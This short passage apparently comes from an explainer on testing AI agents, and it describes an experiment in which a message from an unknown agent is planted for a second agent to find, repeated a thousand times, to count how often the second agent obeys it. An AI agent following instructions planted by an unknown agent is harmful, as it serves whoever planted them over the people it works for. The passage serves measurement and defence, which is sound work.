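Engineers can still use an incident to design an experiment that measures a failure rate. For example, they could leave a message from an unknown agent where another agent will find it, repeat this a thousand times under fixed conditions, and count how often the second agent follows the message's instructions.
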